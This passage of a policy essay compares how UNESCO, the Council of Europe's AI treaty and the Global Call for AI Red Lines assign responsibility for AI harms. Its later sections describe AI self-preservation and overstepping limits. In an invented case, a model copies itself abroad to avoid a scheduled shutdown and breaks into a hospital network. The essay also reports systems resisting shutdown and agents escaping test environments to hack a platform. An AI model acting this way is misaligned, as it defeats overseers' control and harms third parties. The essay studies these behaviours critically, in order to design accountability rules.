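- Require the agency to assess the agent's ethical impact, and open the assessment to the public where appropriate (paragraph 53).
- Give an independent authority the job of monitoring what AI does to people who depend on welfare (paragraph 62).
- Investigate harms and provide redress (paragraph 55).
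- Where the law leaves it unclear who is liable, clarify it (paragraph 68).

UNESCO's main tool for helping states implement the Recommendation is the readiness assessment. Under paragraph 49, it helps "interested Member States" identify how prepared they are in scientific, economic, educational, legal and other respects. Governments added the word "interested" during the negotiations. Russia wanted to go further and make the assessment available only on request, arguing that evaluating states was not UNESCO's business. Many governments disagreed, and a senior UNESCO official explained that the organisation would offer practical tools and guidance.

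A readiness assessment is weak evidence that a state has applied the paragraphs on responsibility, because it describes how prepared the country is to act across a wide range of subjects. A country could have excellent universities, fast networks and a national AI strategy but no rule on who compensates a woman whose benefits an AI agent has wrongly stopped.

IFACCA, a federation of arts councils, carried a headline that Chile had launched a national AI policy and introduced an AI bill "following UNESCO's recommendations". This suggests that the Recommendation can prompt legislation, although "following" may mean only that the bill came afterwards, and a bill is not yet a law. The headline also does not show whether Chile's legislators took up the paragraphs on responsibility or some of the many others.

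The ban on legal personality in paragraph 68 is the provision whose influence is hardest to trace, because a state can comply with it by doing nothing. The law does not ordinarily treat software as a person, so a state's statutes will look the same with or without the paragraph's influence, unless its legislature grants software legal personality or, as some have, expressly forbids it. The provisions on liability and redress would leave clearer traces, because a state that lacks such rules has to write them.

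## The Council of Europe: from a 2019 statement to a treaty duty

UNESCO asks its members to ensure that someone can always be held responsible for an AI system, but the request is not legally binding. The Council of Europe has put a duty on the same subject into a treaty. Five years before the treaty, the Council's Commissioner for Human Rights published a much firmer but non-binding statement.

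### A commander in a civilian text

On 14 May 2019 Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, set out ten steps for governments in *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019). The Commissioner is an independent official who advises member states but cannot make law for them. Under one of the steps, responsibility for human rights violations that occur when people develop, deploy or use an AI system "must always lie with a natural or legal person", even if no "responsible human commander or operator" directly ordered the measure that caused the violation.

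Suppose the benefits agency gets rid of its clerk and lets the agent stop payments on its own. Nobody then decides to stop the woman's payments. The weapons principle covers responsibility for *decisions*, so the agency could argue that there was no decision for anyone to answer for. That argument fails under Mijatović's sentence, which also covers measures that nobody ordered. The word "always" also rules out the answer that nobody is responsible, which the weapons principle leaves open. Responsibility can never lie with software alone if it always lies with a person, so she did not need to mention machines.

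The sentence covers less than UNESCO's paragraphs, because many mistakes are not human rights violations. The European Court of Human Rights has treated benefits that people are legally entitled to as possessions, which the state may not take away arbitrarily. If the agency corrected its error within a week, the woman would probably have no human rights case. She would have a stronger case if she had lost her home while the agency ignored her letters.

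"Commander" is an unusual word in a recommendation that is mostly about matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to work. The GGE's principle (d), agreed the year before, required "a responsible chain of human command and control", which uses much the same vocabulary in a different order. This similarity is some evidence that the wording was borrowed.

But the recommendation has a closer precedent at the Council of Europe. The Parliamentary Assembly's Recommendation 2102 of 2017, which predates the weapons principle, had already ruled out the excuse that an AI system decided for itself. The military word suggests that someone involved saw autonomous weapons as the clearest example of a machine that acts without orders, but it does not show that anyone was working from the GGE's list.

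Mijatović's sentence requires that someone be responsible, but it offers no method for choosing the person. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, worked on that problem in *Responsibility and AI* (2019), a study for a Council of Europe expert committee. She separates responsibility for what has already happened from responsibility for preventing harm in future, and compares several legal models for the first kind. The models would treat the woman's claim very differently:

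- If the law punishes or charges only those who meant to do wrong, she gets nothing, because nobody meant to stop her rent money.
- Under a negligence rule, she has to show that somebody took less care than they should have, for instance by giving one clerk 400 cases a day.
- Under strict liability, she needs to prove only that the agent caused her loss. The agency pays even if it was careful.
- With compulsory insurance, a fund pays her, and the question of who was at fault can wait or never arise.

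The last two models work even where Matthias would find nobody responsible, because they do not require anyone to have foreseen the harm. This gives lawyers good reason to worry less than philosophers about responsibility gaps, at least where money is an adequate remedy. Mijatović's sentence also left much for national parliaments to decide. A state could comply by adopting any of the last three models, and the woman's chances of being compensated would depend on which one it chose.

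### What Article 9 requires

The treaty is usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, though its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the European Union and 11 countries from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Mexico, took part in the negotiations. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

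Under Article 9, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that result from activities within the life cycle of AI systems.

Article 9 places the duty on states. An agency, a developer or a clerk has no obligations under it, only under whatever national measures a state uses to comply. Paragraphs 66 to 70 of the explanatory report describe what those measures should achieve. These paragraphs are guidance, since the report does not provide an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

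According to paragraph 66, states need mechanisms that make the "individuals, organisations, or entities" responsible for AI activities answerable for the resulting harm. This means first identifying who was responsible for an activity, such as designing, testing, supplying or operating the system, and then making them answer for its impact.

The two steps get around part of Matthias's argument. Even if nobody could have foreseen this error, it is easy to identify who tested the agent and who decided to switch it on. If those people must answer for what followed from their work, then someone is responsible. Kiener and Porter reach similar conclusions by philosophical argument. Like theirs, this solution gives the woman someone to question without settling whether that person deserves blame.

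The treaty does not specify what being "answerable" involves either. The explanatory report lists civil and criminal liability, procedures for contesting official decisions, and specific duties for operators only as things a state's measures "may include". The same person might therefore receive damages in one state but only a chance to appeal in another.

Paragraph 68 calls for "clear lines of responsibility" and for the ability to trace actions and decisions back to specific people or entities. In the benefits office, the easiest action to trace is the clerk's click, because the software records it with a name and a time. If that is the only record, an investigator can trace the decision no further than the clerk. Going further requires a record of who accepted an error rate of one in 200 and who set the workload. The paragraph partly addresses this by saying that the tracing should recognise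 "the diversity of the relevant actors" and their different roles.

According to paragraph 69, transparency makes it easier to assign responsibility because those concerned can see how a system produces its outputs. But according to paragraph 61, even those who designed or deployed a system often cannot see exactly how it reached an output. The records would therefore have to be mostly about people. A state can require an agency to document who approved what, even if nobody can explain the computation.

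Paragraph 70 adds a duty that applies before any harm occurs. States should ensure that those responsible for AI systems consider the risks and act to prevent them. This is Yeung's responsibility for the future, and it would help the next 400 claimants more than even a well-documented investigation of a past mistake would.

### Was there ever a sentence about machines?

Neither Article 9 nor its commentary states that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Three earlier Council of Europe drafts show how the provision developed: the *Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the *Revised Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

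| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | Treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states ensure | "a continuous chain of accountability, responsibility and legal liability" | Accountability, responsibility and legal liability | Accountability and responsibility | Accountability and responsibility |
| For what | "any unlawful harm" | Unlawful harm or damage to human rights | Violations of human rights | Adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
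| By what means | States "ensure" it | "measures necessary" | "measures necessary" | Measures that states "adopt or maintain" |
| Providers and users of AI | Natural or legal persons, public authorities or other bodies | The same | No definition | No definition |
| Review by a human | A right | A right | Unspecified safeguards | Unspecified safeguards |
| National defence | Excluded | Excluded | No exclusion in the article on scope | Excluded |

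None of the three accountability articles has a sentence about machines, so there is no evidence in the drafts that negotiators wrote one and later removed it. A delegation could still have suggested one in a meeting. The drafters may have seen no need for it, because the first two drafts defined the providers and users of AI as natural or legal persons, public authorities or other bodies, which in practice excluded software. Those definitions were gone by July 2023. The treaty's explanatory report refers to responsible "entities", a term that would not exclude an AI system if a parliament made it a legal person.

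The explanatory report's commentary on Article 7, which protects human dignity, comes closest to excluding machines from responsibility. It warns against treating AI systems as human "in a way which interferes with human dignity". The GGE's principle (i) also warned against anthropomorphising the technology. But the Article 7 warning concerns people's dignity, and the commentary draws no conclusion from it about who answers for harm.

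The negotiators removed a "continuous chain" of liability, which was stronger than a sentence about machines would have been. Such a chain would leave no gap between developer and agency where responsibility could vanish, much as an army's chain of command is supposed to work. Japan's government objected early. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it listed the paragraph among several that seemed "too ambitious" and doubted that states could implement it. Negotiators dropped the chain from the next draft and the term "legal liability" from the one after that. The compilation does not show whether Japan's objection was the reason.

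The right to human review also disappeared. The first two drafts would have let people have a human review any decision affecting their rights that an AI system had taken or substantially informed. The treaty provides for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" without specifying a human reviewer. This is a loss for the woman in the benefits office. The clerk spent 72 seconds on her case before anybody knew something was wrong, while someone reviewing it after her complaint would at least have known about the back pay.

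Other changes worked in victims' favour. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, objected in the same compilation to the phrase "unlawful harm", because conduct that is lawful under a country's own legislation may still breach international human rights law. The treaty refers instead to "adverse impacts", which avoids this problem. The Council's committee on democracy and governance wanted public-sector accountability to cover design and procurement as well as deployment. The explanatory report mentions procurement in its commentary on scope, which matters here because the agency made its most important decisions when it bought the agent.

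Paragraphs 7 and 8 of the explanatory report list the documents that negotiators took into account or drew inspiration from. The list includes UNESCO's Recommendation, the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the EU's AI Act, G7 codes of conduct, and the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit on AI safety. It does not include the weapons principle. The treaty therefore has a documented link with UNESCO's Recommendation, but not with the Geneva weapons talks. The report doesn't connect the Recommendation with Article 9 in particular.

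The omission of the weapons principle is only weak evidence that the negotiators were unaware of it, because they also left out Mijatović's recommendation, which they almost certainly knew. Her office belonged to the same organisation, and her recommendation had also asked for clear lines of responsibility. Still, nothing in the treaty's wording points to the weapons talks. Article 9 lacks the phrase about transfer, and Strasbourg had paired accountability with responsibility since the Assembly's text of 2017. The wording most likely developed independently within the Council of Europe.

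### Where states have room to manoeuvre

Under Article 9 a state may "adopt or maintain" measures. According to paragraph 17 of the explanatory report, "maintain" allows states to comply by applying rules they had before the treaty. This is reasonable in itself. A country with good administrative courts and a working law of negligence should not have to pass a new act just because its benefits office has started using an AI agent.

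However, each state judges for itself whether its existing rules are good enough. The measures can include circulars, guidance and internal procedures that have no legal force. The treaty also lets states adjust their measures to the severity and probability of the harm, so a government that considers its benefits agent low-risk can do less about it.

The treaty gives companies more latitude when they aren't acting for a public authority. Its principles apply in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, so Article 9 covers the agency and, through its contract, the developer. The explanatory report names welfare benefits as an example of where AI can affect human rights. But if the developer sells the same agent to a private insurer, which uses it to stop disability payments, a state may either apply the treaty's principles to the insurer or take "other appropriate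 measures", which can be voluntary. The state must declare which it has chosen.

The declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, show different choices. Norway will apply the principles to private actors, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. Once the treaty is in force for Norway, a Norwegian whose insurer relied on the agent could point to Article 9, while a Ukrainian would first have to find out what the other measures were. The two earliest drafts didn't give states this choice, because they applied to public and private actors alike.

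The treaty also exempts research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. Once a system is released, its design and development should "in principle" comply with the treaty, so the developer's engineers are not permanently exempt.

The exclusion of national defence removes the whole field in which the weapons principle arose. It comes from the organisation's founding statute, which places national defence outside its scope. The exclusion therefore did not require anyone to reject the weapons principle, and the negotiators could hardly have written a rule for commanders even if they had wanted to.

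In the 2022 compilation, the International Commission of Jurists asked for the exclusion to be deleted. It accepted that the Council has no authority over defence, but argued that human rights law still applies to what armies do. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to suspend some rights in wartime, which would be unnecessary if the Convention did not apply in war. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, proposed a compromise that would keep the exclusion but have the parties declare that they want to prevent the spread of autonomous weapons and will seek another binding agreement on them. This declaration would have explicitly linked the Council's treaty to the weapons talks in Geneva, but the treaty does not include it.

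Japan noted in its comments that nobody can sharply separate military from civilian AI while engineers are still designing it. The intelligence software that ranks buildings for a colonel might also rank flats for the police to search. The explanatory report to the finished treaty distinguishes such uses by their purpose. The treaty covers ordinary police use of the software but not the army's use, and a state need not apply it to police use where its national security interests are at stake. The same programmers, working on the same code, could therefore be subject to Article 9 for one customer but not for another.

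### Is a loose duty better than a firm sentence?

Mijatović's recommendation and the treaty are strong on different elements of a responsibility clause:

| Element | Commissioner's recommendation, 2019 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of machines | Implied by the assignment to persons | None |
| Assignment to persons | "Always" a natural or legal person | Implied: states make the responsible individuals or entities answerable |
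| Reserved decisions | None in the responsibility sentence | None |
| Life-cycle scope | Development, deployment and use | Design to retirement, with an exemption for most research |
| Force | Advice to member states | Binding on states that ratify, once in force; defence excluded |

The treaty's advantage in the last row arguably outweighs everything else. A government can praise the Commissioner's sentence and do nothing, but a party to the treaty must be able to point to an actual measure. During the negotiations, Global Partners Digital, a campaign group with observer status, wrote in its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that the first binding framework for AI could "radically drive up protections on human rights".

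The group was commenting on the draft of January 2023, which still included legal liability and the right to human review. The Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (May 2023) gives evidence of what "maintaining" existing measures would mean in practice. In it, Mijatović reviewed progress since her recommendation and found that member states had been slow to regulate private companies' use of AI and relied almost entirely on data protection law to deal with abuses. Human rights law already applied to AI, but enforcement was "often lacking" and oversight "sporadic". She thought some governments were waiting for the negotiations in Strasbourg and Brussels to finish. If such a government then announced that its old rules satisfied Article 9, it would have used the negotiations to justify inaction both before and after the treaty was agreed.

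She also found that in 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to require public bodies to assess an algorithm's human rights impact before using it to evaluate or make decisions about people, and to publish the result. Such a law would force the benefits agency to examine its error rate before any payments stopped. Article 9 would allow other states to adopt one but would not clearly require them to.

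How much the duty constrains a state depends on how bad its existing law is. If a parliament exempted the benefits agency from all liability for automated decisions and abolished appeals against them, nobody would have to answer for the woman's lost rent. The state would be in breach, since it is hard to see what measure it could point to. If she could appeal but would lose her home during the two-year wait for a hearing, critics could argue that the state had still fallen short, because the explanatory report refers to "effective" attribution of responsibility. The government would reply that it has maintained a mechanism, and both positions would be reasonable. In a state with quick appeals and a fair liability law, Article 9 would change nothing.

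The woman also could not enforce the duty herself, because the treaty creates no court. Each party sets up its own body to oversee compliance, and the parties meet to review how the treaty is working. She could still take her state to the European Court of Human Rights under the older human rights convention, as she could before Article 9 existed.

On balance, the treaty duty is worth more than a statement that machines cannot be responsible. No government proposes to hold the benefits agent responsible, so negotiators could have agreed to such a statement without conceding anything, and it would have helped the woman very little. But the sceptics are right that other things were lost. The Council of Europe dropped the word "always" between 2019 and 2024, and it dropped "legal liability" and the right to human review between the first draft of the treaty and the last. Those parts were the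 most likely to have helped her, though a treaty that kept them might have had fewer signatures.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

A state signs a treaty to express support and later ratifies it to agree to be bound. The European Union ratified the Framework Convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania signed a month later, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

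In late October 2026, Overheid.nl still listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU. Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed as non-members. The EU has also signed, but none of its 27 member states has signed in its own name.

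The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Once both conditions are met, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, had ratified in December 2026, Article 9 would not have bound anyone before 1 April 2027.

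## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Council of Europe's treaty requires states to make someone answerable for the harm AI causes, but it does not list forbidden uses. Campaigners for red lines want governments to agree on what nobody may do with AI and what AI systems must never do, whatever the benefits. Their best-known appeal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 at the meeting that marked the UN's 80th anniversary. According to the launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), three organisations led the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.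 More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki signed as an individual, as did people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The list of organisations includes the Chinese developer Z.ai but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

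### What the signatories ask for

The call is less than 200 words long. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not specify any red lines. Two phrases come close to addressing responsibility.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns that "meaningful human control", an expression from the debate on weapons, will become harder to exert in the coming years. The signatories treat the loss of control as a danger in itself and, unlike campaigners against autonomous weapons, do not connect control with responsibility.

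The signatories also want all providers of advanced AI to be "accountable to shared thresholds". The wording is slightly odd, because a threshold cannot demand an explanation or impose consequences, so presumably some authority would check each provider against the thresholds. The phrase at least covers companies, which the weapons principle does not mention. But it concerns whether a company has stayed within agreed limits and does not settle who answers to the victims if a system causes harm.

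The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not state that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but this is weak evidence that any signatory disagrees. The text had to be short so that economists, former presidents and AI developers could all sign it, and its purpose was to get governments to negotiate.

The campaign's website has a question-and-answer section, with a note that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The wording closest to the weapons principle is in an answer that gives examples of possible red lines, including a ban on weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". The natural reading is that a lawful weapon needs both. However, a government's lawyer could argue that the ban covers only weapons that lack both, so a swarm of uncontrollable drones would be lawful if a general accepted responsibility for it.

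The signatories have not endorsed even this example. According to the same answer, the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Another answer lists three pillars for a future treaty: a list of prohibitions, ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. Responsibility for harm is not among them. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, a CIVICUS interview with a data scientist who supports the call, says it also seeks "accountability mechanisms", which is a generous reading of the text.

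As precedents, the campaign cites UNESCO's Recommendation for its stance against social scoring and mass surveillance, and the Council of Europe's treaty as the first binding agreement on AI. It does not cite the weapons principle or the Recommendation's paragraphs on responsibility. The weapons debate clearly influenced the campaign's vocabulary, but there is no evidence that the organisers took anything from the GGE's eleven principles.

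### Uses and behaviours

The campaign distinguishes red lines on *uses*, which limit what people may do with AI, from red lines on *behaviours*, which limit what an AI system may do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* makes the same distinction. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre and signed the call, contributed to it, so the campaign may well have got the idea from him.

The article illustrates the difference with surveillance. A law that restricts how the police use AI to analyse video from cameras is a limit on use. But suppose an AI agent is given a legitimate task and starts watching people through their webcams because that would help. A rule about what people may ask for would not cover this, since nobody asked for surveillance. A red line on behaviour would forbid it, whoever gave the agent the task.

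Limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave need different enforcement. A state can enforce a limit on use much as it enforces other laws, by punishing people who break it. For behaviours, the campaign's supporters want rules closer to those for aircraft and nuclear plants. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, argues that developers should have to prove in advance that their system will not cross the line, and redesign it if they cannot. The post concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove this. Nobody can fully trace why such a model produces a particular output, and a model that has learned by imitating people may also imitate human self-preservation.

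A ban on a use implies which people or organisations can break it, such as the police force that runs the cameras, but a ban on a behaviour does not always do so. For example, the Forum's version of one popular red line is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". This wording applies only to the machine, which can never be accountable under the weapons principle.

The campaign's website words its own examples more carefully. Most of them prohibit people from developing, deploying or using something, even where the underlying worry is about behaviour:

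| Example | Kind | Who could break it | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing nuclear launch authority to AI | Use | Whoever holds that authority | Keeping the decision |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Use | Those who deploy or use them | Control and accountability |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | Those who use AI for them | None mentioned |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Behaviour | Those who develop or deploy systems capable of it | "Explicit human authorization" |
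| Systems that nobody can switch off at once | Behaviour | Those who develop them | Control |

The United States and China already accept part of the nuclear example. According to the campaign, their leaders agreed in 2024 that AI should never decide on the use of nuclear weapons and that humans must remain in control. The website's example is broader because it also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which might include deciding that a radar signal is an incoming missile. The 2024 understanding reserves a decision for humans but does not specify who is responsible for it. There is little need to, since the two leaders are known to have the final say. The understanding also makes it less likely that the nuclear paragraph in the REAIM Blueprint was the reason China did not endorse that document the same year.

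The last example in the table is the termination principle, which the campaign takes from the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018. One answer on the website describes it as an obligation to shut down any system over which people can no longer ensure meaningful control, and another describes it as a ban on developing systems that nobody can terminate immediately. An obligation to shut a system down has to fall on somebody, who can be asked why they did not act sooner if something goes wrong. A ban on development makes it more likely that the off switch works, but it does not make anyone responsible for using it.

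People may not always be able to shut down an AI system. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the UN's new scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down. The panel also found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

### A model that copies itself

Suppose a company gives its newest model a week to speed up some in-house software, and a login for renting cloud servers. On Wednesday the model finds a notice that engineers will switch it off that night for maintenance. Without being told to, it rents servers in another country, copies itself there and carries on. To get more computing power, one of the copies breaks into the network of a hospital in a third country, which has to postpone 60 operations.

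A tester had reported in the spring that the model sometimes resisted being switched off. The head of research read the report and approved the cloud login anyway. On Wednesday night the only engineer on duty noticed an unusual server bill and assumed it was for a backup.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that AI agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). No human had committed them, so his description leaves open whether anyone was guilty.

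In the imagined case, the Forum's red line by itself establishes that something forbidden has happened. This is useful because the company cannot pass off the copying as a clever feature. But the red line does not identify who must explain the event to the hospital.

The website's version is better because it bans developing or deploying systems *capable* of unauthorised replication. Under this version, the company was in breach before Wednesday, because it had already built such a system. But the company could argue that it did not know the model was capable of this, since one tester's report about shutdown does not prove that a model can copy itself. If regulators cannot show that it developed a forbidden system, it could also argue that it never "deployed" the model, which it used only in-house. It is also unclear whether the foreign firm that rented out the servers has deployed anything.

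The five elements of a responsibility clause would each add something:

- *Exclusion of machines.* The company can still announce that the model acted on its own and against instructions, which is true. It can no longer offer this as a reason why the hospital should look elsewhere for an answer.
- *Assignment to persons.* Somebody has to answer. If the clause requires a "human", the engineer who misread the bill is in an awkward position. If it names the company that developed the model, the hospital can deal with an organisation that has money, records and the power to change things.
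- *Reserved decisions.* The red line already contains this element in part, because it requires "explicit human authorization". But the company may argue that the cloud login authorised whatever the model did with it. A better clause would require a person to approve the copying itself.
- *Life-cycle scope.* The inquiry has to go back to the tester's report and the head of research's decision. It also has to go forward, because the company remains responsible for finding and stopping the copies.
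- *Force.* The company, the servers and the hospital are in three different countries. If only the company's own country has such a rule, the hospital may have to sue abroad and the police may be unable to seize the servers. A treaty could oblige all three states to cooperate.

Force probably matters more here than it did for the benefits office, where the woman, the agency and the clerk were all subject to the same law.

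### What a combined clause could look like

The following illustration does not come from any government or campaign. "Provider" means the company or other legal person that developed the system.

> 1. An AI system must not copy itself to computers outside its provider's control unless a person with authority over the system has approved that copy in advance.
> 2. The provider is responsible for any breach of paragraph 1, whether or not anyone ordered or foresaw it. This responsibility cannot be transferred to the system.
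> 3. Before anyone uses the system, including anyone in the provider's own organisation, the provider must show an independent authority that it will comply with paragraph 1. Paragraph 2 does not replace this duty.
> 4. These duties begin with the system's design and last until no copy of it is running.
> 5. Each state that joins this agreement must make these duties part of its law.

Paragraph 2 makes the company answer for things nobody foresaw, which Matthias and Sparrow would think unfair to an individual. It is less unfair to a company, which can learn of the condition before deciding to build the model and can charge its customers accordingly. The paragraph deliberately omits the engineer. The company may still discipline an engineer who was careless, but it cannot satisfy the hospital by doing so.

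Some providers will find paragraph 4 very harsh. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run it, and the company would have to answer indefinitely for copies it cannot find or stop. A government that wants to allow open models would need to transfer the duty, at some point, to whoever modifies or runs them, which would still be a transfer from one person to another.

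### Should red lines come with such a clause?

The main argument for the clause is that rules can only be enforced against a person or company. The campaign imagines national regulators that license advanced AI systems, audit them and impose severe penalties, so someone has to apply for the licence, open the records and pay the fine. The OECD post similarly puts the burden of proof "squarely on the developer". The clause would therefore make explicit what supporters of red lines mostly assume already.

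Writing the assumption down is useful because it is less clear than it looks. The World Economic Forum's article describes "shared accountability", in which developers, deployers and end users are all responsible for compliance. In the hospital's case, the developer might blame the cloud firm for renting servers to an unknown customer, the cloud firm might blame the developer for giving the model a login, and both could be partly right. Unless the rules specify who has to deal with the hospital first, the hospital could spend years trying to establish that.

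The clause would add much less to red lines on uses. If a police force runs a forbidden surveillance system, it will probably be clear whose system it is.

One argument against the clause is that it could replace prevention with blame after the event. The OECD post warns that fines, liability and even criminal penalties "cannot deter behaviours that lead to irreversible loss of human control". Fines and liability may also fail because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If the copies had disabled a power grid and caused $50 billion of damage, a company worth $2 billion could have lost only 4 per cent of that, so it would have had too little reason to spend money on avoiding the rest. And if people cannot regain control, there may be no court able to hear the case.

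This objection seems right about a responsibility clause that replaces a duty of prevention, but the illustration includes both responsibility and prevention. It is unclear whether both would survive negotiations. Paragraph 3 is by far the most demanding part of the clause because, if the OECD post is right, current developers could not meet it and would have to keep their best models switched off. Paragraph 2 is much less demanding. In the weapons talks, negotiators kept the sentence about machines and accountability but dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions". If campaigners offer governments a responsibility clause alongside a red line, governments might accept only the clause and call it a red line.

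A second worry is that a company could name a responsible official instead of making its system safe. To comply with paragraph 1, the company might appoint a vice-president who approves 400 copies a day, as quickly as the clerk approved stopping benefits. The campaign's organisers heard this concern in December 2025 at a London workshop of 76 experts from 16 countries. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, participants thought it would always be difficult to verify whether a human in charge of a military system was exercising judgement or merely "rubber-stamping" what the machine proposed. They also expected governments and AI companies to claim, on grounds of national security, that superficial human oversight was enough to exempt them from a red line.

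It is hard to do without some human approval of copying. The company could avoid the problem if paragraph 1 banned all copying by AI systems, but companies run their models on many servers at once, and an agent that installs software may have a good reason to install a copy of itself. The best protection is probably to prevent the company from using the approval as a defence. Under paragraph 2, the company answers for breaches however many officials it appoints, and under paragraph 3 it still has to show that the system will not copy itself without approval.

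The campaign's example about weapons has a related weakness that is harder to fix. A red line is supposed to allow no exceptions, but a ban on weapons "without" human accountability lets an army use those weapons once it makes someone accountable. The more a red line depends on human responsibility, the less it prohibits. Those who think that no machine should ever select a human target would do better to say so and address responsibility in a separate sentence.

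On balance, the clause is worth adding to red lines on behaviours, provided that it holds a company accountable and comes after the duty to prevent the behaviour. If governments will agree to only one, the duty of prevention is worth more, because the hospital needs a working network more than it needs to know whom to sue.

### What governments had done by December 2026

Under the campaign's timetable, states might endorse a few initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The UN's scientific panel could publish a brief on which lines were clear enough to verify, and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance could summarise an agreed set in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. This is more modest than the call itself, since treaty talks would only be starting when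 the deadline for an agreement arrived. The OECD post describes the goal as a "political agreement", which would be easier to reach in time.

The India summit does not seem to have produced any red lines. The campaign's account of its first year mentions a workshop it held in Delhi during the summit but no endorsement by states, which it would very likely have reported. Ministers did discuss the risks. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises a panel session with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, at which Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of autonomous agents.

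The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. One of its four themes was human rights and human oversight, according to *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Governments had little in common on that theme. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* found more common ground on giving every country access to the technology. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported general calls for cooperation and safety but no red lines. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

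The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" under its mandate, quoted in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). It could report which behaviours testers can reliably detect but could hardly tell governments to ban them, even though it might have seemed a natural ally because Ressa and Bengio co-chair it.

Support for limits grew in September, after the summer's incidents. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). On 21 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). AFP's *Leaders push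 for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the measures they wanted as binding. If such testing covered self-replication, it would serve much of the purpose of paragraph 3, but the call does not oblige its 22 signatories to introduce it.

Two days later, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Some proposals came from the companies that a red line would restrict. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would be a red line on a use of AI, the kind for which it is easier to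 identify a responsible person.

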